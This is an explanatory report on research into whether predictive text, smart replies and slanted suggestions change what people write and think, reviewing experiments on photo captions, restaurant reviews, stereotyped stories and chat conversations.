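# Whether predictive text changes what people say, from phone keyboards to brain-computer spellers

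## How text suggestions work and what counts as changing a message

Predictive text is software that offers a writer words to accept instead of typing them. Examples are the strip of words above a phone's keys, the ready-made answers under an email and the grey text ahead of the cursor in a mail program. All of these use a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to the next word given the text so far. People who accept suggestions press fewer keys. Researchers were late to study whether these people also end up saying something different.

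*Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020) traces predictive text to systems for poor typists and people with motor impairments. Many people still depend on it as an aid. Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) covers the devices and methods that people use when they cannot rely on speech, for instance because of cerebral palsy, a stroke or motor neurone disease. Some select letters with a switch or their eyes. A few, who can barely move, use a brain-computer interface (BCI) speller, which lets them select letters or words through measured brain activity. These methods are far slower than talking, and a slow answer often arrives after the conversation has moved on, so each selection that a suggestion saves matters more than it would on a phone.

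Predictive text has become a default for people who don't use communication aids. Higgs, McCallum and colleagues (2021), in *RE-AIMing Predictive Text*, describe its move from those aids into standard smartphone keyboards and popular email programs. In January 2026, Google announced in *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* that all Gmail users would get suggested replies and an email-drafting tool for free.

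### How a language model ranks continuations

*Two Models are Better than One* (2022), a study of privacy in Google's phone keyboard, describes the model the app used at the time. The model scored each of the 9,502 words in its dictionary based on what the user had typed, then converted the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A keyboard can then show the few most likely words. If the user has already typed "th", only words that begin with those letters are candidates.

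For a longer suggestion, the program multiplies. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016), in *Smart Reply*, score a whole answer to an email this way:

P(reply | message) = P(first word | message) × P(second word | message, first word) × …

Suppose that, after an invitation, the model gives "I'll" a probability of 1/8 as the first word, "be" 1/2 after that, and "there" 1/4 after that. The reply "I'll be there" then has a probability of 1/64. Each extra word shrinks the product, so ranking phrases by probability alone would nearly always favor short ones. Gmail's Smart Compose, which completes sentences as people type, corrects for this by taking the logarithm of the product and adjusting it for the length of the phrase (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019, *Gmail Smart Compose*). The program cannot try every sequence from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, so it keeps a shortlist. It extends each candidate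 with the most likely next words, keeps only the best results, and repeats until the candidates reach the end of a sentence or a maximum length. Gmail shows the highest-scoring candidate only if its score exceeds a threshold.

Designers also adjust the ranking. Kannan and colleagues restricted Smart Reply to a vetted set of common sentences and marked down answers that would suit almost any email. According to *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017), if two of the three answers are positive, the system makes the third negative. Chen and colleagues found that their model offered "him" after a sentence about an investor and "her" after one about a nurse, so they removed every suggestion containing a gendered pronoun. The suggestions on screen are therefore likely continuations that also satisfy the designers' rules. Experimenters intervene at the same stage to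 build a slanted assistant, one set to favour a particular sentiment, topic or opinion.

Surprisal expresses how unexpected a word is to a language model. It is minus the logarithm of the word's probability, and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | text so far)

A word's surprisal rises by one bit each time its probability halves. Suppose a person has typed "let's meet at the", and the model gives "station" a probability of 1/4 and "aquarium" 1/1024. "Station" has a surprisal of 2 bits because 1/4 is two halvings, and "aquarium" has 10 because 1/1024 is ten halvings. The surprisals of successive words add up because their probabilities multiply, so if the words of "I'll be there" have 3, 1 and 2 bits, the phrase has 6. Chen and colleagues grade their models by averaging a measure of this kind over real emails, and the average fell from 3.39 to 3.26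 when the model also received the subject line and the previous message.

Suggestion bars are designed to offer low-surprisal words. If a writer wants to send a friend to the aquarium but accepts "station" instead, the message loses 8 bits of surprisal and names the wrong place. A writer who meant the station all along has only saved some typing. A message's meaning can also reverse with little change in surprisal, since "I loved it" and "I hated it" may be about equally probable.

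### Keyboard bars, smart replies and inline completions

A predictive keyboard usually offers three single words, which change after every tap. Refusing them takes no action, but it does take attention. On the keyboard that Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos built, typing while ignoring the suggestion bar produced the same text as typing without one. But Quinn and Zhai (2016) stress in *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction* that suggestions are not "cognitively free", because the user has to notice them, judge them and act. Phone typists already divide their gaze between the keys and the text, as *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing* (2026) points out, and the bar gives them a third place to look.

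A smart reply is a short, complete answer to a received message, offered as a button. It appears once, after the user has read the message and before they start writing. Gmail's original version appeared only when the model expected a short answer. A user who rejects all three suggestions has to write the whole reply, so rejecting them means more typing than rejecting any other kind of text suggestion. In 2016 the feature was already helping with 10% of mobile replies in Inbox, then a Google email app. Newer versions sound less like stock phrases. Google's help pages describe suggested replies that match the tone and style of the user's past emails and that the user can edit before sending. Schenck and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Google Messages is working on personalized Smart Replies*, found unfinished code for a similar text-messaging feature, which may never be released.

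Inline completions appear at the cursor, where the writer is already looking, rather than in the keyboard bar. They range from part of a word to a full sentence. The writer accepts one with a single key or, as with the keyboard bar, refuses it by continuing to type. Smart Compose recalculates on almost every keystroke, and its engineers required it to respond within 60 milliseconds nine times out of ten, fast enough to seem instant.

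For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people straight after they had written an opinion piece with an assistant of this type, which showed suggestions after a pause of about two seconds. "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," said one participant, who began typing fast enough to keep suggestions from appearing. Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs from an earlier experiment, in which people with the assistant had suggestions on screen for about 110 of the roughly 250 seconds they spent on the task. In a simulation, the ordinary pauses of people writing without the assistant would have kept suggestions on screen for only 72 seconds. From this difference, they cautiously estimate that people with the assistant spent at least 37 seconds reading and judging suggestions.

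The length of a suggestion matters as well as its position. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) summarises a comparison by Fu and colleagues of whole-email and sentence suggestions. People edited the whole emails and finished sooner, but they felt more agency and wrote more original content with sentence suggestions.

### Four things a suggestion might change

A suggestion can change the wording of a message, its topics, the opinion it expresses, or the opinion the writer holds afterwards. Suppose a mother is writing to a friend about her daughter's school, which has moved its start time to half past seven.

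| What changes | What she sends |
|---|---|
| Nothing (she writes without suggestions) | The new start time is brutal. Maya's wiped out by lunch. I'd go back to the old one. |
| Wording | The new start time is hard. Maya is very tired by lunch. I'd go back to the old one. |
| Topics | The new start time is brutal. The traffic is terrible in the morning. I'd go back to the old one. |
| Opinion expressed | The new start time is brutal. Maya's wiped out by lunch. But I think it's a good change overall. |
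| Opinion held afterwards | Any of these messages. A week later she tells a survey that she supports the new time, which she would otherwise have opposed. |

Content shift is a difference between what a person writes with suggestions and what the same person would have written without them. It includes changes in wording, topic and expressed opinion. Attitude shift is a change in the opinion the person holds. Finding it requires asking the person, because the message may not reflect what they think. For example, someone in a hurry might tap a cheerful suggested reply about a timetable they still dislike.

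These categories are not sharply separated. "Very tired" is milder than "wiped out", and enough swaps like that would turn a complaint into a remark. The distinction is still useful because the consequences differ so much. The change in the second row of the table makes the message her friend reads a little less vivid, while the change in the fourth gives her friend the wrong idea of her views.

### Why the acceptance rate does not measure content shift

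Companies usually report how often people accept suggestions. Fortune (2026) reported an internal Google figure that 70% of enterprise users of Help Me Write, Gmail's drafting tool, accepted its suggestion. *The Future of AI-Assisted Writing* (2023) describes an experiment in which participants accepted more than half of the suggestions they had asked for and at least 35% of those that appeared unprompted.

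These numbers are large, but they don't show whether any message changed. Some participants in the 2023 experiment thought the unprompted suggestions were unnecessary because they were so close to what the participants were about to write. Accepting such a suggestion saves keystrokes without changing the message.

The acceptance rate can also miss real influence. Arnold, Gajos and Kalai (2016), in *On Suggesting Phrases vs. Predicting Words for Mobile Text Composition*, found that when a bar of single-word suggestions offered the word a person went on to use, the person typed it by hand 44% of the time. The person may have already had the word in mind or may have picked it up from the bar, but an acceptance count leaves it out either way.

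Suggestions can also influence what people write when they reject them. One of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees, who was writing about social media, disliked the assistant's praise of it so much that they wanted to argue back. They rejected the suggested sentence but wrote about its subject. In the logs, people who had seen at least one suggestion on a topic had 1.65 times the odds of writing about that topic in words they typed themselves.

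Suppose two assistants are each used for 100 messages. People accept the first one's text in 70 messages, but in 66 of those it matches what they were going to say, and its rejected suggestions have no effect, so it changes 4 messages. People accept the second one's text in only 20 messages, but 15 of those differ from what they were going to say, and another 10 messages change because people saw a suggestion and rejected it. The second assistant therefore changes 25 messages, even though its acceptance rate is less than a third of the first's.

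### Why a group without suggestions is needed

Some of the association behind the 1.65 figure may come from writers influencing the suggestions, rather than the reverse. An inline assistant builds its suggestions from the text so far, so a person already moving towards the topic of loneliness will tend to see suggestions about it. Bhat and colleagues say their work is not strictly causal.

To tell whether a suggestion changed a message, we would have to know what the same person would have written at that moment without it, and nobody can observe that. Jeff Hancock, who studies communication at Stanford, acknowledged this problem in 2020 when he discussed the upbeat tone of Gmail's smart replies with Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. Maybe "it's what people would have said anyway, but we don't know," he said.

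Experimenters can avoid this difficulty for groups, though not for individuals, by randomly assigning people to write with or without suggestions. With enough people, the two groups will be similar on average in their opinions, vocabulary and haste, so any difference between their texts that is too large to be due to chance must come from the suggestions. If people chose for themselves, the groups might differ from the start, because those who leave suggestions on may already be terser or busier. In another version of the experiment, each person writes several texts, some with suggestions and some without, in an order that varies between people.

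*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) shows how much a study can overestimate the influence of suggestions if it doesn't compare assisted writing with unassisted writing. Its 47 participants read a short story by O. Henry and did two writing tasks about it, one with an AI suggestion in view and one without. Welzel and Vincent measured how much each text overlapped with the AI's by dividing the number of distinct words the two shared by the number of distinct words in either. The average overlap was 0.108 with the suggestion in view. Without it, participants' texts still scored 0.093 against an AI text they had never seen, because both were about the same story. Only the difference of 0.015 could be attributed to seeing the suggestion, and with so few participants, that difference is right at the edge of statistical significance. Agreement in sentiment rose more clearly,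 from 0.040 without the suggestion to 0.092 with it.

Measuring how each kind of suggestion changes writing requires a comparison with unassisted writing. If essays written with a favourable assistant are warmer than essays written with a hostile one, either assistant could account for the whole difference.

For a long time, studies of predictive text could hardly have detected changes in what people say, because researchers judged the systems by speed and accuracy. According to Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, nearly all of the studies used copy tasks, in which participants reproduce a given sentence as quickly and correctly as they can, so they don't decide what to say. Smart Compose's engineers counted characters saved (over a billion a week), clicks on suggestions, and how often a predicted phrase matched the words in a real email. These measures suit a product meant to reduce typing, but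 a click counts as a success whether the suggestion matched what the writer already meant to say or changed it.

Higgs and colleagues argue that predictive text should instead be evaluated like a health programme, by asking whom it reaches and whether it does more good than harm in ordinary use. A few studies of phrase suggestions let people compose freely, but they had no condition without suggestions, so it remained unclear whether single-word suggestions on a keyboard affected content at all. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos added that condition in a 2020 experiment with photo captions.

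## Photo captions and restaurant reviews written on phone keyboards

For the caption experiment, Arnold and colleagues recruited 111 adults in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. Each person typed captions for twelve photographs on their own phone or tablet. Most of the photographs showed everyday outdoor scenes, such as surfers, kites or a train station. The researchers asked for specific, accurate and concise captions and promised 50 cents extra for the best. They excluded two people whose captions averaged under five words, such as "people flying kites", which left 109 people and 1,308 captions.

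Each participant wrote four captions on each of three versions of the same keyboard. One version had no suggestions. Another always showed three words above the keys. The third showed them only when the model's top prediction passed a probability threshold, set so that suggestions would appear about half the time. Everyone saw the photographs in the same order, but the order of the keyboards varied. Every photograph therefore got captions from all three keyboards, and practice or boredom could not favour one of them.

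The language model behind the suggestion bar was trained on a large collection of existing photo captions. It had no access to the photograph, so after "a man is" it offered the same words whether the man was surfing or waiting for a bus. It predicted well within this narrow kind of writing, and its first guess at the next word was right 46% of the time.

### One unexpected word fewer

To compare captions written with and without suggestions, the researchers needed a measure that did not depend on how the text was typed. They counted a word as predictable if the keyboard would have included it in its three suggestions before the writer typed its first letter, and they applied this test to every finished caption. This measure is cruder than surprisal because it treats the fourth most likely word the same as the thousandth. They corrected typos first because a misspelled word would have counted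 as unpredictable. Typos were much more common without suggestions, appearing in 73 of 436 captions, compared with 24 with the bar always visible and 27 with the part-time bar.

| Average per caption | No suggestions | Always visible | Only when the model was confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words | 14.62 | 13.86 | 13.36 |
| Predictable words | 7.93 | 8.31 | 7.53 |
| Unpredictable words | 6.69 | 5.55 | 5.83 |

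When the bar was always visible, captions had 1.14 fewer unpredictable words, a drop of about a sixth. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, runs from 0.68 to 1.60. Total length fell by about three quarters of a word (interval 0.18 to 1.36). The small rise in predictable words could be due to chance. Captions written with the part-time bar also had close to one fewer unpredictable word, even though the bar was blank about half the time.

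*Predictive text systems change what we write*, an article from Harvard's engineering school (SEAS), gives two captions for a photograph of a baseball player swinging a bat. The one written with suggestions reads "a man is swinging his bat at a baseball game". The one written without them begins "a baseball player wearing number eight swings a bat" and goes on to mention people watching from the dugout. "Man" is common in photo captions, so the keyboard offered it, and the writer could enter it with one tap. "Baseball player" takes fifteen keystrokes. Both descriptions are true, but "man" fits many more photographs. Because two different people wrote these captions, they only illustrate the effect, and the evidence that suggestions caused such changes comes from the averages.

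Arnold and colleagues suggest that the bar led people to skip words as well as swap them, which would explain why captions got shorter. For example, someone about to write "on a green tennis court" types "a", sees "tennis" in the bar and taps it, leaving out "green". The researchers searched the unassisted captions for places where the bar would have offered the word after next, and found at least one in 299 of the 436 captions. Captions written with the bar always visible also had about 0.3 fewer adjectives per caption and about one fewer colour word in every seven captions. The researchers thought of these analyses after seeing the data, so the results suggest a mechanism but do not test it.

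### Lost detail or less padding?

A shorter caption hurts the reader only if it has lost detail rather than padding. When the suggestion bar was always visible, the whole loss came from words that a caption model rated as unpredictable. Padding such as "there is a" tends to consist of predictable words, so the captions probably lost mainly detail.

But unexpected words are not always informative. Arnold and colleagues' list of the unpredictable words that a writer could most easily have skipped included "red", "white" and "desktop", which add detail, but also "is", "on" and "sits", which add very little. Predictable captions can also be good. For a photograph of people on a beach, one of the more predictable captions was "a family of three on the beach flying kites together". A less predictable caption counted five kites and described a man in a red shirt with two children, but did not call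 them a family. Two captions of a train differ in whether it is pulling into the station or pulling away, which no word count would show.

The experiment counted words but didn't test what readers learn from the captions. A direct test would give the captions to new readers and ask them to pick the right photograph from several similar ones. Without that test, the data show that captions lost about one unexpected word, but the idea that they also became less informative is still a plausible guess.

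People wrote their longest captions on the keyboard without suggestions, where they had to tap every letter. This counts against one simple explanation, that they just wanted to type as little as possible, because those captions should then have been the shortest.

At least 89 of the writers believed that a keyboard with suggestions had helped them most to be specific. In a closing survey, all 109 writers chose which keyboard had helped them most with accuracy, which with specificity and which with speed. Only 20 of the 327 answers went to the keyboard without suggestions, and the figure of 89 assumes that all 20 were about specificity.

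### Who gained speed

Suggestions made typing faster overall, but they helped slow typists most. Arnold and colleagues divided each person's typing speed with suggestions by their speed without them, so a ratio of 1.2 means 20% faster. The ratio dropped by 0.14 to 0.29 for each additional character per second a person could type without suggestions. Some of the fastest typists were slower with suggestions, but the experiment included too few of them to say whether this is generally true.

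The reason is probably the time it takes to use a suggestion. *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing to Guide Intelligent Text Entry* (Li and Feit, 2026) cites earlier eye-tracking research which found that selecting a suggested word can take up to three times as long as an ordinary keystroke. Tapping a suggestion to save the last two letters of a word may therefore lose time, while tapping one to avoid ten slow keystrokes saves a lot. Li and Feit also report that faster typists largely ignore suggestions. The caption analysis relates typing speed only to time saved, not to the number of unexpected words lost, so it doesn't show whether the content of faster typists' writing also changes less.

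Several features of the experiment probably made the suggestion bar more influential than the one on an ordinary phone. The bar's model specialised in the kind of sentence people were writing. The keyboard had no autocorrect, which made tapping a correctly spelled word more attractive. The program also encouraged 48 people to repeat a practice round because they had used no suggestions in it. Arnold and colleagues say they do not claim that commercial keyboards have effects of this kind and size.

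### Words compared with phrases

A suggestion of several words gives the writer more to read and more to adopt at once. Arnold's doctoral dissertation, *Impacts of Predictive Text on Writing Content* (2020), fully describes the 2016 experiment in which he, Gajos and Kalai compared single-word and phrase suggestions. Twenty students each wrote four reviews of restaurants they had visited, two on each of two keyboards. Both keyboards offered three single words, and one also showed the five words most likely to follow in small print under each suggestion. Writers could enter a phrase on either keyboard by tapping the same button repeatedly, one word per tap, but only the preview let them see the words in advance.

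With the preview, writers entered 45% of their words by tapping suggestions, compared with 28% without it. They also typed out words that were already suggested less often, 28% of the time instead of 44%. The text also changed. In reviews written with the preview, 63% of the words matched a suggestion on screen at that moment, whether tapped or typed, compared with 51% in the other reviews. In a 70-word review, the minimum length, that is about eight more words that the keyboard had suggested.

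The preview did not save time. Writers entered the words of a phrase faster when they could see it, but they paused longer before and after using a suggestion. Overall, they wrote 20.0 words a minute with the preview and 20.9 without. Eleven students preferred single words and nine preferred phrases. Some said the phrases gave them ideas about what to say. Others found the phrases trite and said single words let them write in their "own words".

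The sample is very small, with only 16 people left after Arnold excluded 19 of the 80 reviews because the writer had entered more than 95% of the text from suggestions. The excluded writers may have been rushing to finish, but their text also followed the keyboard most closely, so dropping them may hide some of the effect. The experiment may also overstate the effect, because the preview was new to everyone and Arnold expects that people used it more than they would have once the novelty wore off. Every keyboard tested offered suggestions, so the experiment shows only that phrase suggestions moved reviews closer to the model's predictions than single-word suggestions did.

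### Restaurant reviews with a slanted keyboard

Suggested phrases can also carry an opinion. After "the", a keyboard can offer "staff are super friendly" or "only good thing about", and accepting either one commits the writer to a different kind of sentence. In *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2018) asked whether such phrases make reviews kinder or harsher.

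The researchers first checked whether an ordinary phrase keyboard already favors positive or negative phrases. They trained a model on Yelp restaurant reviews, using equal numbers from each star rating so that praise would not dominate. They then took real reviews, cut each one off partway through, and asked people to compare what the reviewer had written next with what the model would have suggested. At the start of a sentence, people judged the model's phrase more positive in 164 of 263 cases. Single words showed no clear difference. The researchers were not sure why a balanced set of reviews produced positive phrases, but they noted that even angry reviews contain friendly passages, such as an opening about the friend who recommended the place. Gmail's smart replies have a similar tendency to be upbeat.

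To build the slanted keyboards, the researchers had the model produce 400 candidate phrases at each point, with 20 continuations for each of the 20 most likely next words. A second program estimated how likely each phrase was to come from a five-star or a one-star review. Each keyboard started with the three most probable phrases, then replaced them with more positive ones in one version and more negative ones in the other. A replacement had to be at least 36% as probable as the phrase it displaced, so its surprisal could be at most about 1.4 bits higher. They added this limit because the most extreme phrases were often ungrammatical or off the point, and people in pilot tests ignored suggestions that seemed irrelevant.

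Thirty-eight people from a university's volunteer pool took part. Before seeing the keyboard, each listed four places they had visited, two better than average and two worse, and gave each a star rating. They then reviewed all four, so each person wrote about a good and a bad experience with each slant of suggested phrases. The researchers called the phrases "shortcuts" in the instructions because a word like "suggestion" might have implied that people were supposed to follow them.

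This produced 152 reviews. Three raters who did not take part in the writing scored every sentence from 0 (none) to 2 (clear) for positive content and separately for negative content, since a sentence can praise the food and complain about the service. Each review's two scores were the averages across its sentences. The raters agreed closely.

Reviews written with the positive slant averaged 1.22 for positive content, compared with 0.98 for those written with the negative slant, a gap that would very rarely arise by chance. Arnold and colleagues found that switching from the negative to the positive keyboard had 77% of the effect of a one-star increase in the writer's own rating. That rating still strongly predicted how positive the review was, so people did not simply adopt the keyboard's slant.

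Negative content did not differ measurably between the two keyboards, but the experiment did not test whether a keyboard that mostly offered complaints would make people more critical. Both keyboards' suggestions leaned towards praise on average. When the researchers scored sample phrases with an automatic tool that runs from −1 to +1, the positive keyboard's phrases averaged 0.23 and the negative keyboard's 0.07.

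In the same check, the positive keyboard's phrases were not measurably more positive than those of the unaltered model, so the manipulation mainly made the negative keyboard less cheerful. Arnold and colleagues interpret their result as positive phrases intensifying praise, leading people to write clearly positive sentences where they would have written mildly positive ones. But no group wrote without suggestions, so it is equally possible that the less cheerful phrases made reviewers' praise weaker. The experiment does show that the tone of the phrases influenced the tone of the reviews.

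The writers made more favourable comments about the positive keyboard than about the negative one, and most did not seem to mind the influence. One noticed it: "At times I felt like the predictions were guiding my writing." The set-up may also have revealed its purpose to participants, who were asked about good and bad experiences and, after each review, about the tone of the shortcuts. At least one realised that the researchers were interested in sentiment.

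### A larger test of single words

Both keyboards used models that are weak by current standards. The review model chose each word from the previous four, and the caption model was a small neural network of a type now rarely used. Better prediction could strengthen or weaken the effect. If a model more often predicts what the writer already means, accepting its words will change the text less, but people will also accept more of them and may check them less. When Li and Feit simulated typists, more accurate suggestions led to more use but also to overreliance, and accuracies of 60–70% gave the best balance.

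*When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024), presented at a conference in April 2026, tested single-word suggestions from Llama 2, a newer model. Its 414 participants each continued seven short stories on a phone keyboard, from openings such as "I went to the doctor yesterday. The doctor said that". A control group of 74 saw no suggestions. The other 340 saw up to three suggested words at a time from a model with hidden instructions to follow a stereotype or go against it, for example by making the doctor a man or a woman. Baumler and Daumé registered their study in advance, whereas the caption researchers refined their analysis after seeing their first results.

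The table gives the number of characters that people wrote as men for every one they wrote as a woman.

| Character | No suggestions | Suggestions of a man | Suggestions of a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Detective's partner | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |

Suggestions of a woman changed the stories a great deal. Suggestions of a man raised the ratios, but the effect was not statistically significant because so few people had written about women in the first place. This suggests that predictive text generally can't change much when it matches what most people would write anyway.

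Participants evidently did not just take whatever word was easiest to select. Even when every suggestion pointed to a woman, men were still at least as common as women. In some versions of the president story, the suggestions favored a threatening leader, but only 8 of those 162 stories had one, about the same proportion as in the rest.

Unlike the captions, the stories did not change in length. Stories had to reach 100 characters, while caption writers were asked to be concise, so neither result is likely to hold for phone writing in general.

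The participants in this study were inventing stories. Someone who invents a doctor usually has no particular doctor in mind, so accepting "she" misreports nothing. The caption writers had a photograph in front of them and the reviewers had eaten the meal, so their texts could be wrong or incomplete in a way that an invented story cannot. The changes in those two experiments were smaller, about one word in a caption and a quarter of a point on a two-point scale.

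## Chat conversations with smart replies

In a chat, unlike in the caption and review experiments, someone writes back. The other person reads each message, forms an impression of the sender and answers, so a suggestion that one person accepts can also change what the other writes. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) tested this with smart replies in two randomised experiments, reported in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*.

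### How Gmail picked three answers

Kannan and colleagues describe how Gmail's original system chose its three suggested replies. A small neural network first estimated how likely the user was to answer the email from a phone. This step filtered out newsletters and sensitive emails, and only about 11% of emails got suggestions.

To build the vetted list of answers, Google's engineers collected the most common sentences from real replies, used software to group them by purpose, such as thanking or declining, and had people check the groups. The list excluded replies such as "Leave me alone", however likely they were. To choose suggestions, the program went down the model's ranking of the listed sentences and skipped any with the same purpose as one it had already picked. Without this step, a user might have seen "I'll be there" three times in slightly different words.

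The model's highest-scoring answers were mostly positive. For the email "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", nine of the top ten accepted and the other asked what time. After the system lowered the scores of generic answers, all ten accepted. The rule that forces a negative option then put a refusal third, so the user saw "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow".

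Kannan and colleagues suggest two reasons why the model favors positive replies. People may accept more often than they refuse, and they may refuse less directly. Indirect refusals score low because the model ranks each wording separately, and these refusals are worded in many different ways. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people would accept an invitation, 20 in each of three common phrasings, and the other 40 would each decline with a different excuse. The three most likely replies would all be acceptances, even though 40 people want to decline.

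Of the suggestions people used, 45% were in the first position, 35% in the second and 20% in the third, which usually held the contrasting answer. People may have used the third suggestion less because it came last or because they wanted to refuse less often, but these figures don't show which.

### How people had answered the same emails

In *EnronSR*, Shay, Davidson and Grinberg (2024) compared smart replies with what people write unaided, using emails from the energy company Enron that became public after a US government case. In May 2022 they created 150 Gmail accounts to stand in for 150 Enron employees, re-sent about 20,000 of the old emails and recorded the smart replies Gmail offered. For 3,406 of the emails that arrived, they had both Gmail's suggestions and the reply the employee had written about twenty years earlier.

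The suggestions averaged 3.2 words, compared with 10.1 for just the first sentence of the human replies. A program that labels text as positive or negative rated 81% of the suggestions positive, and it rated human replies negative twice as often as suggestions. Two other programs gave similar results. For an email in which one employee had written "I do not want my name in the article," Gmail's three suggestions were "Will do.", "Thanks, I'll take a look." and "Looks good to me."

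Shay and colleagues also scored how close the replies were in meaning, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (as close as possible). Even the closest of Gmail's three suggestions scored only 0.25 on average. The match was slightly better when the employee was writing to someone more senior (0.29) than to a peer (0.23). From this, they suggest that smart replies may make the sender seem a little less authoritative, but they didn't ask any readers how the sender came across.

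Gmail suggested no replies for nearly two thirds of the emails that employees had answered. It also suggested replies to about 5,000 emails that had no human answer in the collection. Such suggestions might prompt people to answer emails they would otherwise have ignored, which would be an unusual way for predictive text to change what people say.

The employees never saw Gmail's suggestions, so the comparison shows how much a message would change if someone tapped one, not that Gmail changed what anyone wrote. Someone who wants their name kept out of an article can ignore all three buttons and type. The age of the emails is probably not the main reason for the gap, since Shay and colleagues found outdated language in no more than 7% of a sample of replies. They also had GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, answer the emails. Its replies were less consistently positive than Gmail's and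 their first sentences averaged 9.5 words, but their similarity to the human replies was still only 0.31.

### Strangers chatting with and without smart replies

For their first experiment, Hohenstein and colleagues recruited 219 pairs of Mechanical Turk workers and had each pair chat on a website built for the study. Each pair had to agree on three changes Mechanical Turk should make to deal with unfairly rejected work, an issue that affected the participants themselves. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see or not see smart replies from a Google model, so some pairs had two people with smart replies, some had one, and some had none. Nobody knew whether their partner had smart replies or which incoming messages were smart replies. The conversations averaged just under seven minutes and 21 messages.

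Smart replies made up 14.3% of messages on average. People who had them sent 10.2% more messages a minute, but their partners did not speed up measurably. The faster rate doesn't necessarily mean that people reached agreement sooner, because a tapped "OK" and a typed proposal each count as one message.

Hohenstein and colleagues measured emotional tone with VADER, a program that uses a word list and a set of rules to score a message from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive). The table shows how much more positive people's messages became when they had smart replies and, separately, when their partner sent smart replies. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if smart replies had no effect.

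| What changed | Tone of all the person's messages | Tone of typed messages only |
|---|---|---|
| The person had smart replies | +0.026 (p = 0.04) | +0.019 (p = 0.18) |
| The partner's messages went from 0% to 14.3% smart replies | +0.025 (p = 0.045) | +0.030 (p = 0.03) |

The published figures for the partner's smart replies compare a partner who sends no smart replies with one who sends only smart replies. The table shows these figures scaled down to the average level of use.

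These shifts are tiny on a scale two points wide. The second row is still interesting because people typed a little more warmly when their partner sent smart replies, though they couldn't tell which messages those were. If this result holds up, a suggestion can affect the words of someone who never saw it. Both p-values in that row are close to the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the study needs repeating.

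### Sending a suggestion or only seeing it

Someone with smart replies might sound more cheerful because they send cheerful suggestions, or because reading the suggestions makes them type more cheerfully. Hohenstein and colleagues tried to separate these effects by scoring only the text people had typed. The difference in tone then fell from 0.026 to 0.019 and was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that merely showing the suggestions had not affected people's tone.

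That conclusion is too firm. Nearly three quarters of the difference remained in the typed messages. The 95% confidence interval for this remaining difference runs from about −0.01 to +0.05, which includes both no effect and an effect larger than the original difference.

Leaving out tapped smart replies also makes the comparison less fair. If one person taps "Sounds good" and another, who has no suggestions, types it, removing the tapped message takes a friendly remark out of the first person's total but not the second's. This could hide an increase in the warmth of what people typed. A cleaner test would show people suggestions they could read but not send.

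The second experiment varied the tone of the suggestions. Hohenstein and colleagues assigned 291 new pairs to one of four conditions, and this time both people in a pair had the same kind of smart reply:

- Google's usual suggestions
- positive phrases, such as "I like it"
- negative phrases, such as "No you are not"
- no suggestions

The positive and negative phrases came at random from a list, regardless of what the pair was discussing. Even so, conversations with negative phrases were about a third of a standard deviation more negative in tone than those with either positive phrases or Google's suggestions. The tone of suggestions also carried over into restaurant reviews written with slanted keyboards.

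Google's suggestions had about the same effect as the phrases chosen to be positive, which fits the tendency of Gmail's suggested replies to be positive. But conversations with Google's suggestions were not significantly more positive than conversations without suggestions. The first experiment also found only a very small rise in positivity, so ordinary smart replies seem to make chats slightly more cheerful at most.

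Hohenstein, DiFranzo and colleagues (2021) made a stronger claim in an earlier preprint of the article, which had the same title. They reported 299 pairs for this experiment and stated that both Google's suggestions and the positive phrases made conversations more positive than negative phrases or no suggestions did. The published article uses the same test result only for the comparison between positive and negative phrases. It also reports a p-value of 0.58 for the comparison between Google's suggestions and no suggestions.

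When the researchers removed smart replies from the second set of conversations, the four conditions had nearly the same tone (p = 0.78). This is better evidence that the shift in tone came from sending suggested replies, although removing them makes the comparison unfair in the same way as before. Because both people in a pair had suggestions, this experiment can't separate the effect of a person's own use of them from that person's reaction to the partner's messages.

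### Why partners liked smart replies but not suspected ones

After the first experiment's chats, people rated how cooperative the communication had been, using statements such as "we often criticize each other". They also rated their partner on adjectives such as "kindhearted" and "shy". The researchers combined these adjective ratings into scores for dominance and affiliation (warmth and friendliness).

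Heavy users of smart replies might have been less interested in the conversation to begin with, so Hohenstein and colleagues relied on the random assignment, with a method that economists call instrumental variables. In its simplest form, it compares people whose partner had smart replies with people whose partner did not, and divides one difference by another:

effect of use = difference in average rating ÷ difference in the share of smart replies received

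Affiliation ratings would rise by an estimated 21.79 points if a partner went from sending no smart replies to sending only smart replies, which is far beyond ordinary use. At the average level of use, 14.3%, the gain is about 3.1 points on a scale from roughly −14.5 to +14.5. Cooperation ratings rose by about 2.2 points at that level, while dominance ratings did not measurably change.

The random assignment gives good evidence that people liked their partners better when those partners had smart replies. Attributing the improvement to the smart replies that partners sent assumes that the suggestions affected people only through those replies. If partners also typed their own messages more warmly after reading the suggestions, some of the improvement came from that.

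The researchers also excluded six pairs in which more than 75% of the messages were smart replies. Only pairs with access to smart replies could be excluded this way, which makes the groups slightly less comparable. The ratings therefore come only from conversations in which people typed at least a quarter of the messages themselves.

Suspected use of smart replies had the opposite association. After the chat, the researchers explained what smart replies were and asked people how often they thought their partner had used them, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). People who suspected more use rated their partner as less cooperative, less friendly and more dominant. This was true even after the researchers adjusted for how many smart replies the partner had sent.

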